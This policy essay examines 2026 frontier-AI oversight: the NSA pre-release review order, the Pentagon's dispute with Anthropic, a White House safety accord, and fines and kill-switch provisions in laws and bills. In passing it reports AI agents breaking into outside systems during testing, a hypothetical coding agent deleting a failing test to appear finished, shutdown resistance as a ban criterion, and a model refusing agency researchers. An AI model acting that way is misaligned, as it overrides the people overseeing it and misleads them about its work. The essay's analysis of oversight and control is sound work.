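The federal government already has a review with a time limit shorter than 90 days, although Congress never voted for it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that invites AI developers to let security agencies examine their most capable models before release. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't place new duties on companies unless a statute allows it, so the review depends on developers' consent. Much of the argument since June has been about whether developers are free to refuse.

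Anthropic alarmed officials in April with Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of Trump's executive order would have made review compulsory, and a draft he abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days to review each model. The final order made the review voluntary and cut the period to 30 days.

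### What the order provides

The order gave several agencies 60 days to produce classified benchmarks of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and a procedure for using them. A model that scores above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, decides which models qualify. He has to consult other officials, including the White House's cyber and science advisers, but he doesn't need their agreement. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

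Under the procedure, a developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can choose those partners together with officials. The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners, although early access is valuable to any company with networks to defend.

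One clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as a source of licensing power, but they keep their powers under other laws, including export controls. Another clause denies private parties any right to enforce the order in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order.

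The benchmarks cover only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would fall below the threshold.

### How officials have applied it

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos model and to Fable, its public version. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, calls this a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable for all users, probably because a public website cannot easily check its users' nationality.

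On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners instead of the public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company's explanation that the government had asked for a limited preview and knew who was taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Before the voluntary procedure existed, officials had already delayed a model and then approved it, much as a licensing agency would.

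The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right think tank FAI, agrees and calls the programme a "de facto involuntary" licensing regime. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* instead presents the order as a victory for those in the administration who want faster development. These readings are compatible because the order itself imposes little and the pressure came from other powers. However, the evidence for de facto licensing is still thin because it covers only two companies' models in a single month.

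The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Some developers did see it in advance, but Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, found that officials had largely left out those who publish open-weight models. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for publication. By mid-October the White House still had not published it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

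The government's civilian testers, who work at a small Commerce Department division now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have become less visible. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften the findings, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more money.

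### What a secret threshold protects

There are good reasons to classify a hacking benchmark. If the questions leak, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and their models' scores will no longer measure ability. A realistic test may also contain unrepaired security holes or reveal which methods of attack the NSA considers most useful. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, can publish the accident a reactor must withstand without making the test less accurate.

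Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA has applied it fairly. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and a model qualifies if it completes 30. A model with a 28% chance of completing each task would still qualify by chance in more than a third of tests. With 1,000 tasks and a threshold of 300, it would qualify in less than a tenth of tests. A developer who knew only that its model had qualified couldn't tell whether the result was clear or due to chance. It also couldn't plan, because it wouldn't know how close its next model was to the threshold.

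Courts would have the same problem if the review became compulsory. Judges can read classified evidence in private, but a licensing law that restricts speech needs clear standards, and an applicant can hardly argue that it meets a standard it isn't allowed to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith", and the public would also need faith in an institution to accept a classified verdict on a model.

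The agencies could keep less secret. School examiners publish the syllabus, the pass mark and past papers, and hide only the questions for the next exam. The NSA could likewise publish the kinds of attack it tests, the number of tasks, the threshold and the margin of error without revealing the tasks themselves, and let outside experts with security clearances check the results. Developers could still prepare for those kinds of attack, but they could not memorise the answers.

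Security agencies have already published useful guidance. On 16 October the NSA and two civilian agencies issued ten voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit gaps, to build ways to stop them quickly, and to start or resume a training run only when the company's leaders are satisfied with its risk assessment. The guidance also defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaches its operator's limits. The July attack on Hugging Face would fit this definition even though OpenAI had not released the agents. But the definition of a near miss depends on whether a worse outcome was "reasonably foreseeable", and Ortega thought an engineer on call at night could not make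 that sort of judgement.

### The case for and against vetting by security agencies

The NSA's main advantage is expertise. Its staff attack and defend real networks, hold security clearances and know of security flaws that no civilian tester can study. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that a workable compulsory regime would need a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous, though the order disclaims any such regime. Many proposals for AI regulation lack that measurement.

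Early access could also help defenders. The order sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to collect newly discovered security holes and coordinate repairs. At the repair rate assumed earlier for open weights, a 30-day head start would be enough time to fix a tenth of the holes. But only the government gets access during those 30 days, so software companies can't start repairs unless officials tell them where the holes are.

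This is awkward for the NSA, which also breaks into foreign networks and can no longer rely on a security flaw once someone has repaired it. An interagency process decides, largely in secret, which flaws to disclose. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, predicts that the review will operate as a classified intelligence function because the NSA director, rather than a civilian standards agency, makes the decision. Developers therefore have to trust that the NSA will test their models for danger without adding them to its own tools. The order mentions limits on how officials may use the models, but it leaves the details to the unpublished framework.

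Critics also fear favouritism. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), from ICLE, a research centre generally wary of regulation, praises the order for keeping review voluntary but warns that classified benchmarks could favour established companies and give future administrations leverage over developers. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that choosing partners could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical government that lets one political party use a new model before an election and denies it to the other.

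None of this shows that the June controls on Mythos and Fable were wrong. The Center for American Progress accepts that they may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. Its distrust of this administration comes largely from the government's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and congressional override. Several bills would make security review of models compulsory.

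### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The two sides later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

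In late February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a few days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he threatened to cancel its contract and either label the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the last two threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. He refused the terms. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to replace them. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work within a day.

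On 3 March Hegseth formally decided to exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). He relied on two laws. One, a section of the military code, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a sensitive system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Either designation allowed the Pentagon to stop its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. Such designations had normally applied to companies with links to foreign adversaries.

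Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first and permanently barred the Pentagon from enforcing it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that she found the designation invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional punishment for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy.

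On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The evidence included a case in which Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency, and another in which Anthropic said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during a mission. It had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could offer updates.

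The majority also concluded that FASCSA does not require a hostile motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed and would have ruled for Anthropic. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon skipped procedures the law requires before excluding a supplier, but the majority called this a harmless error. Unlike Lin, the majority found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and not from its public advocacy.

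The Pentagon's restrictions remain in force because it needed to win only one of the cases. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government can now use a law associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against any American company whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs.

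On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The breadth of the new definition makes that argument hard to accept. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

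### When the state is also a customer

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the government's case on CNBC that day, in an interview that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces. He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, even though the military's suppliers develop weapons. If they build Claude into their products, its limits also apply to the military. Another argument for the Pentagon's position is democratic accountability, since voters can remove the politicians who decide how the armed forces fight but not a company's managers.

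Anthropic argues that a supplier that states its limits openly is not a saboteur. The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and bought another model. Instead, it applied a security label that also affects the company's business with defence contractors, without giving the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The military's conduct raises doubts about how urgent the risk was. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, although it may have done so only because it had no replacement ready.

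The Pentagon has a reasonable concern about reliability, because a model that refuses an order at the wrong moment can endanger soldiers. That concern justifies keeping Claude out of weapons and command systems, including those that contractors build, but it is a much weaker reason to bar a contractor from using Claude to draft paperwork for the same project.

Asking what would make the government lift a sanction helps show whether a security power is serving safety. Anthropic could probably have avoided the designation by accepting the disputed contract term, which would not have made its model weights harder to steal or its tests more thorough. The Pentagon was using a security law to get better terms as a customer. Khlaaf and West had warned that security arguments would lower safety thresholds, and in this case officials punished a developer for keeping restrictions it had adopted partly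 for safety. The June export controls seem more closely connected to safety because they followed the discovery of a dangerous capability. But the government published no test that Anthropic could pass to get the controls lifted, so outsiders can't check whether they serve safety.

Nuclear regulation is a precedent for separating these roles. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission built the country's nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Critics argued that it couldn't regulate an industry it was trying to expand, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The 2026 order does the opposite for AI, because the NSA belongs to the department in dispute with Anthropic. A civilian agency could make the final decision and have the NSA do the testing, which would keep most of the expertise and reduce the conflict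 of interest.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
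- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or specify a testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Of the four parts of a safety standard, the accord has a vague target and a private inspector that each company chooses and pays, but it lacks an agreed form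 of proof and a sanction.

Trump had said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. According to Gizmodo, on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton used to chair the federal securities regulator, so he has experience with a system where companies hire their own auditors under public supervision. The accord gives him no power to inspect or fine companies.

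Administration officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December. Each should have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committee review its compliance by then. The dates help show whether a company has taken these steps, but not whether its controls work.

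### Whether a voluntary promise can be coerced

Officials can coerce people with an unstated threat. In 1963 the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that wrote to book distributors about titles it found objectionable. The commission had no power to ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited them to ask what they had done in response. The Court treated this as a system of censorship because people do not lightly ignore such hints from officials. In 2024 the Court was stricter about evidence. It dismissed a lawsuit over government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts.

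Both considerations apply to the GPT-5.6 preview. The government had forced a rival's model off the market two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to see the request as more than a suggestion. Altman's complaint shows that the company would otherwise have released the model to everyone. This comes close to coercion, even if no official threatened anything. OpenAI may also have wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer, and outsiders can't easily separate that motive from fear.

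The accord is a weaker example. Anthropic signed it while fighting the government in court, and every signatory knew what had happened to Anthropic. Refusing would have felt risky, which may explain why all six leaders signed on the same day. But the accord contained little that the companies opposed. OpenAI had already asked Congress for mandatory rules and proposed safety cases for training, and Anthropic had let METR's researchers work inside the company. No signatory is known to have accepted a commitment it would otherwise have rejected.

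Such pressure is also a poor way to make developers safer. Within four months, the government punished Anthropic for restricting Claude too much and then for releasing a model that was too capable. A company that can't predict the next penalty has reason to seek officials' favor, which may do nothing to reduce the risk from its models. Officials could threaten a company that refused to carry out the accord, but they would have no agreed test for whether a company had carried it out well. For example, a signatory could meet the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor by choosing an undemanding one.

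## Fines, shutdown orders and prison terms in AI laws and bills

Companies face no fine for ignoring the White House accord. The European Union and three American states, however, have passed binding laws for frontier developers, and members of Congress have proposed daily fines, shutdown orders and prison terms. Whether such penalties would change a developer's behaviour depends on how much compliance costs, how likely a violation is to be detected, and how much the developer would lose if it were.

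### When a penalty changes a decision

Since the economist Gary Becker published the idea in 1968, economists have treated the decision to break a rule as a calculation. Let C be the full cost of complying, including revenue lost through delay. Let p be the chance that the authorities detect and punish a violation, and F the penalty. A company that cares only about money complies if

C < p × F

Suppose a safety test costs $50 million, the fine for skipping it is $100 million, and the authorities would catch a company that skipped it 30% of the time. The expected penalty is $30 million, so the company skips the test. Doubling either the fine or the chance of detection would raise the expected penalty to $60 million, and the company would run the test.

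Doubling a fine usually deters less than doubling the chance of getting caught. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review of deterrence research that the likelihood of getting caught discourages crime much more than the severity of the punishment, and that long prison terms deter little more than shorter ones. Most of this research is about individuals, and a company with a legal department may weigh the risks more carefully than an individual would. But the company pays the fine, and the managers who decided to skip a test may have left by then, so they too have reason to discount a large but unlikely penalty.

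The legal economist Steven Shavell identified another limit in the 1980s: a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost society $10 trillion and that a $3 billion precaution would make it 0.1 percentage points less likely. On average the precaution saves $10 billion, so it is worth buying. But a company with $1 trillion in assets would save itself only $1 billion, because the catastrophe would bankrupt it and other people would bear the rest of the loss. It would not buy the precaution even if it were certain a court would hold it liable. Shavell argued that governments should rely more on safety rules set in advance when the possible harm far exceeds what companies can pay. A company can afford the fine for breaking such a rule, but inspectors have to find a violation that has not yet hurt anyone.

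### Laws in Europe and three American states

The EU AI Act of 2024 has the largest fines. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider must evaluate such a model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission inspects providers through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test the model, and require the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the power to fine began only on 2 August 2026.

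California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires less. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*. No state official inspects the models. The attorney general can sue, but Eastgate Software's *U.S. AI Regulations in 2026* (2026) puts the maximum fine at only $1 million, a limit the statute applies to each violation.

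New York's RAISE Act originally differed substantially from California's law. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to approve it only with an amendment that brought its definitions, duties and penalties close to California's. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) names the state's Department of Financial Services as the overseer, so New York will have a permanent agency to read the reports.

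Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction requires this. It also suggests that three states coordinated their laws, with transparency in California, incident reports and an oversight office in New York, and audits in Illinois.

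CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them. Under this approach, the company writes much of the standard that the state enforces, so a company that promises little has few commitments to break. Whether a company has broken the law can also depend on how it worded its framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without protections that its published framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

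No frontier developer is publicly known to have been fined under any of these laws. That is partly because the laws are new, but it may also be because regulators learn of few violations. The EU's reporting duty covers "serious incidents", defined as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. An AI agent's break-in to a computer system may not count if it causes none of these harms. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach of an Australian health portal in June. LawAI attributes the underreporting partly to legal uncertainty, and recommends a broader reading of the duty and stronger incentives to report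 voluntarily. If a regulator never hears of an incident, the chance of a fine is close to zero, and a fine of 3% of turnover deters no better than a fine of $1 million.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. They would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After an incident, the department could order a company to slow down, restrict or shut down the model. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

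The bill covers a system if it took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and if its operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If officials apply the revenue threshold to each model separately, a new model would be exempt in its first year because it earned nothing the year before.

The bill's definition of an incident is both too broad and too narrow. It includes any case in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished, and Homeland Security would get more reports than it could handle. But the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether the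 bill would cover an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Government lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", and that agents attacking another company have left it. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, but the bill gives it no such power over the definition of an incident, so Congress would do better to settle the question in the text.

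### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House the same month, comes closer to a full safety standard because it has a target, inspectors and several sanctions. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation". The Commerce Department would license these organisations and could revoke their licences. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Breaches of the reporting and verification duties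 could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved failed to meet the target, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer did not make. This partly addresses the weakness of the credit rating agencies, which kept selling ratings after many of their top grades had proved worthless. But the developer would still choose its verifier, and with so few very large developers, losing one client could ruin a verifier's business.

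The weakest part is the target, which treats mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic damage. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $5 trillion in benefits and gives it a 4% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $4 trillion, so the model passes. No nuclear regulator would license a reactor on those terms. The amount of danger the law allowed would also depend partly on the developer's forecast of the benefits, which nobody can check in advance.

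The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could also go to prison for up to ten years. Unless it states otherwise, an order would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs or weights, so a company could not evade it by training a near-copy under a new name. The president and other federal officials would have to use this procedure whenever they restricted a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might prevent a repeat of the improvised controls of June 2026, although officials could try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for a restriction.

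The act defines a frontier model using the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department can raise that threshold but can't lower it as algorithms become more efficient.

As introduced, the act would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observed that an earlier draft closely followed the same three laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this draft turned the current minimum into a ceiling and called it a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary of the act,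 in which states could keep stricter laws. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

### Blocking releases and banning superintelligence

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe AI models before release, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were also discussing a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. They had not published a text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. That question is central because the government would hardly be an independent check if it relied on developers' own tests to decide which models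 to block.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and the FRONTIER Act. The cluster of 10,000 H100 chips in the earlier example could reach that threshold in 29 days. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice as many operations, so the pause would stop developers from training another model of that size.

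Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* describes as forced shutdown and legal dissolution. They compare the prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but those are harsher, with a federal minimum of 25 years since 2004.

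The definition will be harder to defend than the penalties. The sponsors' summary covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor could argue that existing models already meet this definition, and a developer could dispute that by naming enough tasks at which they still fail. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists narrower criteria from the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Evaluators could test for each of these. But OpenAI's agents have already shown that they can get into secured systems without permission, so a court would have to decide how many of the criteria a banned system must meet.

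None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In September, Stanciuc (2026) counted three Senate bills, from Kennedy, Sanders and Josh Hawley, none with a timetable for a vote (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its term ends on 3 January, when unfinished bills expire. Democrats will then control both chambers, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. Lau and colleagues count 259 or more Democrats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate. Overriding a veto would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if everyone voted, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats.

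### What the fines amount to

Suppose a developer's revenue runs at $65 billion a year, which is realistic for the largest in 2026. That is about $178 million a day.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Compared with revenue of $178 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.6% of one day |
| New York's RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 1.7% of one day |
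| EU AI Act | 3% of yearly turnover | 11 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation | $2 million a day | 1.1% of each day |
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency order | $20 million a day | 11% of each day |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting and verification | $1 million per violation per day | 0.6% of each day |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 5.6% of each day |

The European figure applies only if revenue is steady, because the Commission bases the fine on turnover in the previous financial year. For a fast-growing company, that can be much lower than current revenue. If the developer earned $15 billion that year, the maximum fine would be $450 million, or about two and a half days of current revenue.

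The expected penalty is smaller still when violations are hard to detect. A company that secretly lacked a working shutdown system for a year would risk a fine of $730 million under the Kill Switch Act. If officials had a 10% chance of finding out, the expected fine would be $73 million, which the company takes in over about ten hours. At a 1% chance, it would be $7.3 million, or about one hour's revenue. A single violation of SB 53 with a 10% chance of detection has an expected fine of $100,000, which the company takes in within a minute. An honest developer might still comply to protect its reputation or because its managers believe in the rule, but the fine would give it little additional reason to do so.

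Officials would usually notice if a company defied an emergency order, so p would be close to 1, and the company would compare the daily fine with what it earns by keeping the model running. If running costs take half of its revenue, a model that brings in more than $40 million a day, or about 22% of the company's total revenue, earns more than the $20 million fine after those costs. The developer's main model would probably pass that mark easily, so the fine alone would not make a company that cared only about money obey.

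A court order would have more effect, because a company that defied it would risk further penalties for contempt and its cloud suppliers would probably refuse to help. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attorney general could get such an injunction without proving irreparable harm, which courts normally require. The Kill Switch Act also lets the government sue, but it contains no prison terms. Congress could also set minimum fines instead of the maximums in the newer bills. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill from 2025, sets a minimum of $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without meeting the bill's requirements. The minimum is low, but a court could impose a larger fine if the company had gained more than that by breaking the law.

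Prison terms overcome part of Shavell's problem, since a wealthy company can't serve a manager's sentence. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. If Nagin's finding applies to executives, raising the maximum sentence from ten years to twenty would matter less than raising the chance of conviction. That chance may be low because responsibility in a large company is spread over many people. A jury acquitted the only person prosecutors tried over the 737 MAX.

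Lawsuits by victims could make detection more likely, because companies watch their own networks and have good reason to trace an intruder. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Crowell & Moring describe two bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents: Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act.

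### What a shutdown order needs

To stop a dangerous model, officials have to know that it exists, who runs it and what it is doing. The public can see a commercial chatbot, but a developer may use its most capable model only inside the company. The FRONTIER Act deals with this better than the Kill Switch Act, because verifiers could examine internal use at the largest developers. Smaller developers would have to report the danger themselves.

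The company also needs a way to stop the model. One model may run as thousands of copies in several data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies. Stopping every copy would not stop what the model's agents had already started, such as a program running on someone else's computer. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve the weights and activity records so that the shutdown does not destroy evidence. Homeland Security would then use an audit, remote data or an inspection to check that the company had obeyed.

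An abrupt shutdown could be dangerous if a hospital or power company relied on the model. The bill therefore requires the department to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure and consider gradual measures, such as limiting the model's speed, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. Customers would need working backups before an emergency, since they could hardly build them in the few minutes that officials might have.

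The legal process has to be fast enough to prevent harm but give the company a fair chance to show that officials are wrong. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The company would have to obey the order in the meantime, though it could ask a federal appeals court to review it. The bill doesn't set a burden of proof for the department's decision.

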